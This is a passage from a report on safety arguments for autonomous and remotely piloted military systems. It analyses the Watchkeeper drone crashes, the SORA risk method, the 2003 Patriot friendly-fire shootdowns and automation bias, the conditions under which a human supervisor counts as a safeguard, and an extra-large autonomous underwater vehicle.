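Some of that evidence came after the certificate. On 12 May 2025, a Protector flew from Waddington to RAF Marham to show that it could divert to an airfield other than its main base, as Shephard Media's *UK RAF's Protector programme hits new milestones, more aircraft expected this year* reported. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Completes Qualification Testing for UK Protector Weapons* later announced the end of safe-separation tests in the United States. These tests check that a released weapon falls clear of the aircraft,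 not whether the crew has chosen the right target.

A design approval is also of limited use in predicting accidents. In September 2013 the Authority issued Watchkeeper with a statement of type design assurance, which confirmed its airworthiness, and the first crash came 13 months later.

### The claims that rest on the crew

Protector has no pilot aboard to look out of the window, so its crew must use sensors, position reports and instructions from controllers to keep it away from other traffic. Suppose Protector and another aircraft are flying head-on at 100 m/s each, and a sensor detects the other aircraft at 8 km. They would meet in 40 seconds. If the warning takes 2 seconds to reach the crew, the crew takes 10 seconds to decide and Protector takes 15 seconds to move clear, the whole response takes 27 seconds, leaving 13 to spare. If the sensor detects the other aircraft at 5 km, they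 would meet in 25 seconds, before Protector could move clear. The safety case therefore needs evidence of how quickly the crew responds as well as of the sensor's range.

Emergencies require more judgement. When both external temperature sensors failed on a Watchkeeper as it climbed away from Boscombe Down in November 2015, the crew consulted their reference cards and decided to continue. Weighing that fault against the value of the sortie could not have been reduced to a rule in the aircraft. A safety case can rely on such decisions only if the cards are right, the crew knows them and the display shows the fault correctly.

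Weapon release is simpler in one respect, because with a human in the loop, no weapon leaves the aircraft if the crew is silent or hesitates. A collision or an engine failure can still happen when the crew does nothing, so the same crew can be a strong safeguard against accidental firing but a weak one against a crash.

*The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System* (Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, 2009) treats a person who stands by to intervene as a safety function, which means that a safety argument must show that the person will perform it reliably. The paper criticises discussions of autonomous systems for often skipping this step and offering the operator as the answer to every hazard. Its main concern is the control-room problem, in which operators of nuclear and chemical plants struggle to stay alert through quiet hours, then suddenly have to act without the practice or understanding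 they need. Pilots and air traffic controllers largely avoid this problem because their ordinary work keeps them busy, but supervising a highly automatic aircraft is more like operating a plant.

They suggest starting by analysing the machine and one responsible operator together, as a single system facing a list of expected scenarios. The analyst should at first leave out any feature that exists only for safety, including an operator whose only job is to intervene, and add that operator once the need is clear. This makes it harder to hide a machine's weaknesses by assuming a perfect supervisor. But they warn that naming one responsible operator can become a way to single out one person for blame.

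### Spending the saved risk once

A crash kills fewer people when nobody is aboard. Under a fixed limit on deaths, the owner can therefore accept some additional risk, perhaps by using cheaper components or reducing operator control. Alexander and colleagues warn that an owner can use this margin only once, and that many people seem to want to use it repeatedly.

Suppose a crewed surveillance aircraft crashes once in 100,000 flight hours, and each crash kills the two people aboard and an average of 0.02 people on the ground. Removing the crew cuts the expected deaths per crash from 2.02 to 0.02, so the aircraft could crash about 100 times as often without increasing the expected deaths per flight hour. A less reliable engine or a less rigorous software process could each make crashes ten times as frequent and stay within that limit, but the two together would reach it. If a less attentive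 ground crew added another factor of ten, expected deaths would be about ten times those of the crewed aircraft.

Moving the crew to the ground may allow only a small increase in the crash rate. If the aircraft flies over a city, where each crash kills an average of half a person on the ground, the rate can rise only fivefold, and engine failures alone exceed that limit. The calculation also treats a bystander's death as equivalent to a crew member's, although the bystander never agreed to take the risk. Recovering the wreck may also put people in danger. Alexander and colleagues cite an accident report about a British Army officer who died in Afghanistan while trying to retrieve a downed uncrewed aircraft.

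### When the link fails

If the radio link fails, a remotely piloted aircraft operates autonomously, following instructions that people gave it earlier. It has a known mission while the link is down. The safety case needs a separate argument for that period.

Loss of the control link need not be rare. If the link fails for a significant time once in every 500 flight hours, the chance of such a failure on a 20-hour sortie is about 1 in 25. If the automatic response then goes dangerously wrong 1 time in 100, there will be one dangerous event in about 2,500 sorties. A squadron therefore cannot treat lost link as an unlikely emergency and expect the crew to handle everything else.

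According to the Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the official investigation of the 2015 crash of a Watchkeeper aircraft, the aircraft followed a lost-link procedure if commands stopped arriving and nobody could restore the link. This procedure would eventually take it to an emergency recovery site. While the link worked, a computer on the ground checked every command against terrain, airspace and gliding distance to such a site. The aircraft's own computer then accepted only valid commands.

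A safety argument for this arrangement must first establish when the aircraft should treat its link as lost. Turning for home at every brief interruption would create needless traffic conflicts, but if the aircraft waited 30 seconds at Watchkeeper's circuit speed of 65 knots, it would travel another kilometre along a path that nobody could correct. The preset route must also suit the aircraft's current position. A route that was clear at dawn may cross busy airspace by noon, so the crew has to keep it up to date and controllers have to know what it is. The aircraft needs enough fuel to complete the route, and it must land or come down where few people could be hurt. When the link returns, the crew needs to know immediately which instructions the aircraft is following.

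Simultaneous faults are harder to deal with. Watchkeeper carried two combined satellite and inertial navigation units. If both failed, or an enemy jammed satellite navigation, the aircraft could work out its position from the range and direction of the data link. If the link was also lost, it could only use dead reckoning, estimating its position from its last known one and its motion sensors. One jammer, or one failure in the ground station's surroundings, might remove several of these aids at once.

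In a simple model, a constant error b in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. An error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, puts the aircraft 450 metres off course after five minutes and 1.8 km off after ten. An aircraft on a preset route that passes 1 km from a village could therefore drift over the village within ten minutes. The safety case has to state how long the aircraft can fly on dead reckoning before it must take some other action.

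### How Watchkeeper decided that it had landed

A team under the French firm Thales built Watchkeeper, a 6.5-metre aircraft with a wingspan of almost 11 metres. Its onboard computer had full control of the flaps, tail and throttle. The crew sat in a purpose-built container on the ground and could influence these only by sending commands, so they were on the loop for most of the flight.

An automatic landing began at a "connect point", where the aircraft lowered its flaps and switched on two laser altimeters. It then descended at 3 degrees, guided by a radar beside the runway or by satellite navigation. Seven metres above the runway, it reduced its descent angle to 1.5 degrees and lined up with the centreline.

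The software then needed to detect the touchdown. An earlier aircraft, the Hermes 450, used a mechanical switch on the landing gear, but the switch had sometimes failed, and the Army wanted Watchkeeper to use rough strips that might damage such a switch. Thales chose to infer contact from the aircraft's motion instead. When the laser altimeters showed less than 1 metre, the computer opened a "ground touch window" and looked for the pattern of acceleration and pitching that wheels produce when they hit a runway. Once it had registered a landing, it set the engine to idle and moved the tail to push the nose down, which put weight on the nose wheel for steering. These actions would cause a crash if the aircraft were still in the air.

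The computer would also abandon a landing if it detected certain faults. The inquiry's table lists 21 causes of an abort, including the crew's own abort command. The crew could override 12 of these causes individually and land anyway. A "master override" cancelled every cause except the crew's own command. It therefore also cancelled protections that had no individual override, including the check for disagreement between the laser altimeters and satellite height close to the ground.

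The master override could also change how the software detected touchdown. Normally the window still opened at 1 metre. But if the laser altimeters failed or disagreed late in the approach, the computer stopped using them and opened the window at 20 metres, to allow for errors in satellite height. At 55 knots in still air, the aircraft would take about 18 seconds to descend from 20 metres and 1.3 seconds from 1 metre. The software would therefore be checking for touchdown for about 13 times as long, almost all of it in the air, where a gust might produce a similar motion.

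### Two crashes a year apart

On 16 October 2014 a civilian crew was landing Watchkeeper WK031 at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth. According to FlightGlobal, the crew took precautions because of the weather, which caused the system to register a landing while the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet up. The aircraft pitched rapidly nose down and was a write-off. Thales later gave a presentation on the use of the master override in this accident, and in February 2015 the head of the Military Aviation Authority issued safety advice.

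Nearly nine months after that advice, an Army crew launched WK006 from Boscombe Down in fog, with visibility of 150 metres. The pilot and the sensor operator were on their first flight since finishing their course. The captain and the officer who authorised the flight saw the weather as a chance to show them how the system performed in poor conditions. Before launching, the crew checked the aircraft's release to service for weather restrictions that would prevent the flight. The weather was forecast to improve but did not.

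During the return, the ground crew found that the runway radar system did not work, so the aircraft had to land by satellite navigation. At 15:33 the crew selected an override for false ground warnings, which Watchkeeper tended to produce when there was cloud beneath it. This step was confusing because the system had swapped two of the height overrides, which was a known fault.

Soon after the connect point, the aircraft abandoned its approach and the crew saw the caution "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT". They repeated the command to land, but the aircraft headed for the start of the recovery route instead of rejoining the approach, so they aborted manually. On the second attempt, the aircraft abandoned the approach again and the same caution appeared. The inquiry's table of 21 causes doesn't list that caution by name, so the crew could not use the name to look up a matching override.

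After discussing the problem with the authorising officer, the crew selected the master override at 15:45. The aircraft passed the connect point for the third time and continued down to the runway. At 23 feet (7 metres), the tail moved and the nose dropped to about 35 degrees below level. The aircraft hit the runway just over 100 metres short of its planned touchdown point and slid for about 120 metres. Nobody was hurt.

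The nose-down command matches what the software did after registering a landing, and the height was far above the usual 1-metre window but well inside the 20-metre one. The most likely explanation is therefore that, as in the previous year, fog disturbed the altimeters and the master override widened the window. According to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability 'not true'*, the head of the Defence Safety Authority attributed the two crashes to flying in bad weather and software flaws, and rejected the claim that the aircraft could operate in all weathers.

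The crew had reason to use the override, because two landings had failed and the forecast gave a 40% chance of thicker fog after five o'clock. But the aircraft had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had been airborne for less than five. Thales recommended the master override for cases where another circuit would increase the risk to life. Another circuit over a controlled airfield would probably have been safer than landing with the automatic checks disabled, provided the crew knew what the override did.

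Inexperience explains only part of this. The pilot had 48 hours of live flying on Watchkeeper and the captain 92, but the authorising officer who joined their discussion had 435. Under its terms of reference, the inquiry had to examine whether the crew had known of the February advice and had enough information to deal with unusual situations.

The landing nominally had two independent safeguards. The software would abort a bad approach, and the crew could abort one that the software missed. The master override removed the first safeguard. The crew still had their abort button, but visibility was 200 metres, there was cloud below 100 feet, and the aircraft would have hit the ground within a second or two of pitching down. The claim that the crew could intervene therefore provided almost no assurance against this failure.

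### Three more losses

The crew had less to misunderstand in the next crash. Defence Safety Authority (2019) investigated the loss of WK042 north of West Wales Airport on 3 February 2017. Janes reported that ice had formed in the aircraft's pitot head, the forward-facing probe that measures airspeed. This eventually disrupted the flight controls, and the aircraft stalled. Watchkeeper had two pitot probes, but a second probe helps less against icing because ice can affect both.

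Seven weeks later, WK043 crashed into Cardigan Bay about 20 minutes after taking off in fair weather on a training flight. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) covers the crash. Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds* reports that the inquiry's main findings were a computer failure and, as a contributory factor, inadequate training.

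In response to the two 2017 crashes, Lieutenant General Richard Felton, the former head of the Defence Safety Authority, said that Thales and the ministry had not fully understood how Watchkeeper worked, had not made the most of simulation or data, and had given those who flew it "a disproportionate level of complexity". This criticism goes beyond poor training, because instructors can teach only what the designers and the ministry know.

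On 13 June 2018, WK050 touched down beyond its planned landing point and hit a tree near a school in Aberporth. Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* (2019) counted it as the fifth wreck in a fleet of 54. *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135* (2018), a short entry in Aviation Safety Network's user-edited database, attributes the loss to a manual override while the aircraft was automatically going around for another landing attempt. If that is right, the crew's action was dangerous because the aircraft had already begun a different manoeuvre.

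The WK050 accident led to a non-statutory inquiry, which accident investigators mostly conduct themselves, instead of a full service inquiry. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released the report after a freedom of information request but withheld some details, partly to protect a contractor's commercial interests. Outsiders therefore cannot check every technical step in the explanation.

### Approving one operation instead of a whole design

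Protector's certificate supports flights over many places because the evidence for it concerns the aircraft's design. Civil regulators have another method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), for operators who want to fly one kind of mission in one place. SORA comes from JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators. Under version 2.5, published in 2024, the planned flight determines how much evidence the operator must produce.

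The operator first finds a ground risk class from the aircraft's size and speed and the population below, then assesses the chance of meeting other aircraft. Together, the two results determine an assurance level from I to VI. Each level sets the strength of evidence required for the design, the crew's training, the procedures and other matters. It also corresponds to a target rate for loss of control, which is 1 in 10 flight hours at level I and falls tenfold with each level, to 1 in a million at level VI.

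Take an aircraft of Watchkeeper's size and speed, flying in airspace closed to other traffic. Its wingspan puts it in the class for aircraft up to 20 metres across. Before any credit for precautions that reduce the harm on the ground, three routes give these results:

| Ground below the route | Ground risk class | Assurance level | Target for loss of control | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence |
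|---|---|---|---|---|
| A controlled area with no bystanders | 3 | II | 1 in 100 hours | 299 |
| Fewer than 5 people per km² | 5 | IV | 1 in 10,000 hours | 29,956 |
| A town with 4,000 people per km² | 8 | None: SORA does not apply | Set by certification | Set by certification |

The last column applies the zero-failure formula and treats each hour as an independent trial. SORA also accepts other evidence, such as compliance with design standards. A fixed route is valuable because the ground beneath it can be cleared, which reduces the testing burden a hundredfold without any change to the aircraft. If the flight over the controlled area had to share busier airspace, in the third of SORA's four air risk classes, its assurance level would rise from II to IV.

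The result holds only while the aircraft stays on the approved route, so SORA has a separate step on containment. This step covers who lives next to the operating area and how reliably the aircraft will stay out of that neighbouring area. Australia's approval of the X200, an uncrewed aircraft, had a similar condition, according to the ATSB, the country's transport accident investigator. If the data link failed, primary and secondary fail-safe modes had to keep the aircraft within its defined area and land it at a set location.

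Military commanders often want more freedom to change a flight than a specific approval allows. A Protector sent to look at an unexpected ship can change course without a new population count, whereas an operator with a SORA approval has to stay within the conditions that the regulator accepted. The type certificate that allows this freedom requires much more evidence. Under either approach, counting people on the ground would not have revealed Watchkeeper's problem, because both aircraft crashed at the airfield where their crews meant to land.

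### Who answers for a machine that operates itself

The duty holder system dates from the 2009 Nimrod review. It works most easily when one group can certify that equipment is "safe to operate" and another can ensure that trained people have "operated safely". Spayne, a researcher at Cranfield University, has examined whether the system still works when artificial intelligence takes over the operator's judgement. The university's *Safe to operate itself safely* describes a project from 2022 to 2026 that combined a literature review with interviews of people from the ministry, industry and universities. The Royal Navy funded the tuition.

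Spayne, Lacey and colleagues (2025), in *Operating itself safely*, use a handgun as their first example. Certificates for its design, calibration and maintenance show that the weapon is safe to operate, and the soldier's training supports the claim that he will know when to fire. They picture the two claims as separate circles that move closer together as autonomy increases and overlap completely if software inside the weapon decides when to fire. The person who certifies the equipment then also certifies its decisions about when to fire. They propose a method for certifying that such a weapon is "safe to operate itself safely".

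Duty holders accept responsibility for a risk to life, so they need to understand what creates it. The interviews can show what experienced people think a duty holder would need, but a certificate of judgement would need evidence of how the weapon behaves before anyone could trust it. Watchkeeper already blurred the line between the programme's responsibility and the user's, even without artificial intelligence in its landing logic. The programme supplied software that decided when the aircraft had landed, and the user supplied a crew who could change the conditions for that decision. A duty holder responsible for the landing had to know how the software would behave after the crew pressed the override.

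## Patriot air defence and the operator's power to stop a launch

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. It has the well-defined task of protecting a given area from certain kinds of threat, and its crew can stop it from firing. Even so, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down an RAF Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard the two aircraft. Both times, the crews had to check the system using information that came mostly from the system itself.

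### How Patriot selects a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. When the radar detects an object, the computer tracks it and classifies it by how it flies. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the factors. An object that falls steeply from a great height resembles a tactical ballistic missile, and one that dives straight at the battery resembles an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The battery also sends a radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), to which a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically.

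The operator's role in a Patriot launch depends on the operating mode, as Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley is a US Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. In semi-automatic mode, a human is in the loop. In automatic mode, the human is on the loop, so the system fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and objects are easier to confuse. When the Army first deployed Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for an operator to direct each step. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly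 all or nothing, giving operators few points at which to influence an engagement.

### A Tornado with a dead transponder

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, the Tornado was returning from Iraq and had just begun to descend towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, a symbol on the Patriot crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it by IFF and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

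The classification was decisive because the battery's orders let it defend itself against anti-radiation missiles but gave it no role against aircraft. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, Patriot's assigned job in this war was to stop ballistic missiles. The criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met those criteria. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

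The lack of an IFF reply was one of the classification criteria. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, which the cockpit did not display. A reply in the encrypted mode, Mode 4, would have prevented both the classification and the launch. The missing reply therefore helped to produce the wrong classification and then seemed to confirm it when the crew checked.

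The crew had few other ways to check an aircraft's identity. Their battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought this made the accident more likely, although Mode 1 would have failed too if it shared the failed power supply. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

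An invented example shows how much the relay could matter. Suppose the crew take 10 seconds to notice the symbol, 10 to query it and 25 to pass a question through the neighbouring battery, and headquarters takes 20 to answer. The answer would arrive after 65 seconds, when the minute had already passed. If a data link cut the whole exchange with headquarters to 5 seconds, the crew would have 35 seconds to spare. The Cove gives a longer interval of three minutes, but that includes the missile's flight, since it runs from the classification to the destruction of the Tornado.

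US investigators found that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and in line with their procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, says that this battery needed human approval for each launch. If so, having a human in the loop who followed the rules didn't prevent the accident.

### An F/A-18 and an order with two meanings

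After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could then stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each launch.

On 2 April, by Hawley's account, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker probably found the F/A-18 while searching for the non-existent target. Under the standby rule, nothing could fire without a human command, but the director did not realise that this command would cause a launch.

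The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that US Central Command instead concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile. If that is right, the classification rules need correcting, whereas Hawley's account points to interference with the radar. Three groups would also have made the same mistake, so adding more people who look at the same track may provide little extra protection.

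An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not aborted the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and attributed the recommendation to hindsight. He had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he has a stake in how people explain the accident. But the Defense Science Board also criticised a "largely automatic" operating protocol and training that taught operators to trust the software.

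### What shared causes do to the tenfold credit

Suppose an air defence system wrongly decides to fire at a friendly aircraft in 1 mission in 100. If an independent supervisor misses 1 error in 10, as the tenfold credit assumes, the rate of wrongful launches falls to 1 in 1,000. If the supervisor relies on the same wrong display and misses 6 errors in 10, the rate is 6 in 1,000. To get back to 1 in 1,000, the system would have to err in no more than 1 mission in 600. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes 1,796 missions without an error, compared with 299 for an error rate of 1 in 100.

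A supervisor can miss 6 in 10 errors without being careless. Suppose 5 in every 9 errors come from faults that mislead both the machine and the supervisor, such as a dead transponder, and the supervisor always misses these. If the supervisor also misses 1 in 10 of the other errors, they miss 6 in 10 overall. Catching all of the other errors would reduce the rate of wrongful launches only from 6 to about 5.6 in 1,000. A separate source of information that cut the shared faults to 1 error in 9 would reduce it to 2 in 1,000, even if the supervisor were no more vigilant.

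Scharre describes the Tornado's loss as the simultaneous failure of three independent safeguards, namely automated target identification, IFF and the human in the loop. The British findings do not support calling them independent, because the missing IFF reply contributed to the other two failures. If three independent safeguards each fail 1 time in 10, all three fail together 1 time in 1,000, but if an IFF failure always makes the other two fail, all three fail together 1 time in 10.

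### Why crews agreed with the machine

Training in the Patriot units encouraged automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had shown that the system misclassified tracks, but that operator training never included this information. Crews instead absorbed a culture of "trusting the system without question". In a safety case, those test results would have been a defeater for the claim that crews could rely on the system's classifications.

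Whether it is reasonable to trust a warning depends on how many real threats there are. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war, and Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the system mistook 1 friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would give about 4 false warnings alongside the 9 real ones, so nearly a third of all warnings would be false. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, the same error rate would make fewer than 1 warning in 200 false. The Defense Science Board similarly judged that the automatic protocol would suit heavy missile attacks but not a war with about 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile.

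Warnings of anti-radiation missiles deserved even less trust. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units: nine against ballistic missiles, two against the friendly aircraft, and none against a real anti-radiation missile.

Long quiet periods also reduce vigilance. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The quiet could last much longer. About 60 batteries were deployed for 30 days, so if each of the nine missiles had concerned only one battery, the average battery would have faced a missile once every 200 days. This is an extreme case of the control-room problem that Alexander and colleagues describe.

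*Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 29 Patriot soldiers, including operators, trainers and evaluators. The soldiers ranked eight problems by how much damage each could do to a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked worst, with an average of 6.9. Losing track of what the system was doing, the problem behind the F/A-18 launch in Hawley's account, averaged 4.3. Automation bias averaged only 3.0, although the warrant officers who specialise in the system worried about it more than other soldiers did.

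Automation bias may have become a minor problem since 2003, but people who trust a machine too much also find it hard to notice that they do. A trial could distinguish between these explanations better than interviews can. For example, testers might show two groups of crews the same 20 recorded false warnings but hide the computer's classification from one group. If the crews without the classification fired at 2 of the 20 and the crews with it fired at 12, seeing the classification would have raised the rate of mistaken firing from 10% to 60%.

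### Limiting the damage after a mistake

Scharre argues that a supervisor is also valuable as a fail-safe, because a person who doesn't prevent the first wrongful launch may prevent the next. He defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do before somebody corrects it. That harm depends on how dangerous the weapon is, how fast it fires, how much ammunition it has and how long the correction takes.

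Suppose a faulty battery has 16 missiles and fires one at a friendly aircraft every two minutes, starting immediately. If its operators need five minutes to recognise the fault and stop the battery, it fires three missiles. If nobody can stop it, it could fire all 16. Batteries running identical software could share the fault, so 60 of them might fire 180 missiles with operators able to intervene and 960 without.

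Scharre believes that human involvement in 2003 kept two separate accidents from becoming mass friendly fire. This is plausible for the fault that killed the Tornado's crew, because the same classification rules would have applied to other aircraft with broken transponders. But the human response was far from perfect. The day after the Tornado's loss, an F-16 pilot destroyed the radar of a Patriot battery that had locked on to the F-16, and the standby rule contributed to the loss of the F/A-18. A safety case could claim that supervisors limit repeated errors, even if they do not prevent the first, but it would need evidence of how quickly they recognise a fault and whether their remedy works.

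Even a low error rate can be too high for a system that often encounters friendly aircraft. The two aircraft lost amount to 1 in about 20,500 coalition sorties, but 18% of the US Patriot engagements. Scharre points out that a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a friendly aircraft each time it meets one might sound safe to policymakers. With two million such encounters in a campaign, it would hit 200 friendly aircraft.

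### Repairs, and the case for automatic fire

Several recommendations made after 2003 addressed causes of error common to the machine and its crew. The RAF's reviewing commander wanted controllers to check every aircraft's IFF after take-off and wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning to cover every way the transponder could fail. The Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4, which had also performed poorly in training exercises, and for better communication between air defence systems. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. A crew can check whether an aircraft is in a corridor even if its transponder is not responding. In its full report, which Hawley quotes in his 2007 study, the Board asked for training scenarios with "unbriefed surprises" and for more of a human-in-the-loop approach.

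The Air Force's immediate response to the second shoot-down was stricter. It barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley says that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule was never tested.

Full manual control would fail against a large attack. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and a crew needs 10 seconds to assess each, it can approve only 6 launches in time. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation. A compromise would be to let the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles and require approval for everything else, but this protects friendly aircraft only if the system classifies them correctly. It had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile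 when it shot the aircraft down.

Scharre prefers the arrangement in C-RAM, which defends American bases against rockets and mortar shells. C-RAM automatically marks a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft, and an operator confirms each target. Using both should protect friendly aircraft better than operator approval alone, especially if the positions of those aircraft don't come from the same sensors that classify the target.

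Scharre also states that the Army has since corrected the problems that led to the Patriot shoot-downs. Hawley, writing a year later, reports that crews now train on incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to question a classification, but that the courses are not much longer and operators still move on before they become truly proficient. Hawley also reports similar mistakes in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. This evidence is more convincing than Scharre's brief assurance. Other air defence crews also still shoot down friendly aircraft. Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that the cruiser USS Gettysburg hit an F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024 in an apparent case of friendly fire. Both aviators ejected safely.

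### What a supervisor must demonstrate to count as a barrier

For about 20 years, American air defence systems had to operate under "positive human control". Hawley says that nobody clearly defined the term, and that developers often took it to require little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". A safety case that multiplies the machine's error rate by the supervisor's error rate needs much more than an operator's presence. US policy now has a category for operator-supervised weapons, which this report discusses with the strike drones.

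A programme that wants to claim its crews miss no more than 1 wrongful launch in 10 should first trace everything on the crew's display back to its source. If the classification and the crew's check both depend on the same transponder, they count as only one safeguard against any fault in that transponder. The crew needs at least one source of information that would still be correct when the classification is wrong.

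The programme then has to show that crews can complete the check in time, which an average time cannot establish. If the check takes 40 seconds on average but 1 crew in 5 needs more than the available minute, at least 1 in 5 wrongful launches will go ahead in automatic mode before the crew finishes checking, and the claim fails even if every crew is alert and sceptical. Crews must also know what each command does in each mode, so the trials should include orders like the one that launched a missile at the F/A-18.

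Testers have to stage enough failures from each important cause, because the 29 tests without a miss that would support a 1-in-10 claim might include only one or two dead transponders. Four causes (for example, a dead transponder, radar interference, a friendly aircraft on a missile-like path and confusion about the mode) would need 116 tests, 29 for each. Testers should mix these with genuine attacks, because a crew that blocked every launch would get a perfect score on the false warnings. They should also use ordinary crews and stage the failures without notice, late in long watches.

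The safety case must also state the conditions under which it gives the supervisor credit. The Tornado might have survived if the battery had not been allowed to operate without its communications equipment, or if the crew had faced stricter limits on self-defence while that equipment was missing. If a condition no longer holds, the safety case should give the supervisor no credit. The machine must then meet the safety target by itself, or commanders must restrict when it can fire.

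*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, so certification should come before the contract award. Patriot's history partly supports this. The Army could change training and firing rules after 2003, but Patriot's all-or-nothing automatic mode came from design decisions made decades earlier. Certification before a contract could examine the displays, modes and sources of information, but it could not establish how often future crews would miss an error, so the programme would still have to test the crews before relying on them.

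## A large underwater vehicle that works out of contact

The people responsible for a submerged vehicle may not hear of a problem until hours after it happens, whereas Patriot's crews had about a minute to question their system's output. They can define the vehicle's mission well by setting the area, duration and task before launch, but they can't help with anything the plan left out. The safety argument therefore depends heavily on what the vehicle does when the plan no longer fits the situation.

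*The challenges of assuring an eXtra Large Autonomous Underwater Vehicle* (King and Nair, 2025) describes building a safety argument for a demonstrator in a fast-moving defence programme. The engineers had designed the vehicle using linked computer models instead of separate documents, and King and Nair based the safety argument on the same models. In principle, if a designer changes the turning circle, engineers can use the models to find which safety claims relied on the old figure. King and Nair used SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), a method from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, for the parts of the argument that concern autonomy.

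According to the paper's abstract, SACE appeared to meet the team's needs, though the abstract gives no measured benefit. The only difficulty it specifies is that King and Nair struggled to find earlier real-world uses of either SACE or model-based safety assurance, particularly in defence, so they had to work out for themselves how to apply them.

### The likely vehicle

The abstract doesn't name the vehicle, but it was probably Herne, an extra-large demonstrator built by BAE Systems and the Canadian firm Cellula Robotics. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *From Innovation to Assurance* (2025) lists BAE Systems as King's employer, and Herne went from first sketches to its first dive in 11 months. Neither source connects the paper with Herne, so this identification is an inference.

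BAE Systems' *British engineers successfully demonstrate UK's first autonomous extra large submarine* (2024) lists protecting seabed infrastructure, supporting anti-submarine warfare and covert surveillance among Herne's uses. Naval News' *More details on UK's Herne XLAUV demonstrations* (2024) reports that the 12-metre vehicle could run for a few days on its batteries. Hydrogen fuel cells, which Cellula was still developing, would let it travel about 5,000 km submerged at 3 knots, a journey of more than five weeks.

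In November 2024, Herne spent two weeks in trials off the south coast of England. It entered a harbour submerged, filmed through a raised mast, identified a target and sent its findings when it was safe. Ocean News' *British Engineers Trial New XLAUV for the Underwater Battlespace* calls the mission pre-programmed. Its planners had set its purpose but not every movement. The software changed the route to avoid several drag nets, and Shephard Media's *First UK autonomous XL military submarine is put through in-water testing* says that Herne can decide for itself whether a discovery justifies surfacing to report it.

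Naval News does not say whether engineers gave Herne the positions of the nets or the vehicle had to find them with its own sonar. If engineers supplied the positions, the trial tested route planning, which is much easier than finding the nets by sonar.

### Why a supervisor cannot step in

Sea water conducts electricity and so absorbs radio waves. In a simple model, a signal's amplitude falls to about 37% of its previous value over each distance of

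d = 250 / √f metres,

where f is the frequency in hertz. At 1 MHz, d is 25 cm, so 5 metres down the amplitude is about one part in 500 million of its value just below the surface. At 10 kHz, d is 2.5 metres, and a signal can reach a vehicle tens of metres down. But such low frequencies require huge transmitters on shore and carry only slow text, and the vehicle can't reply in the same way.

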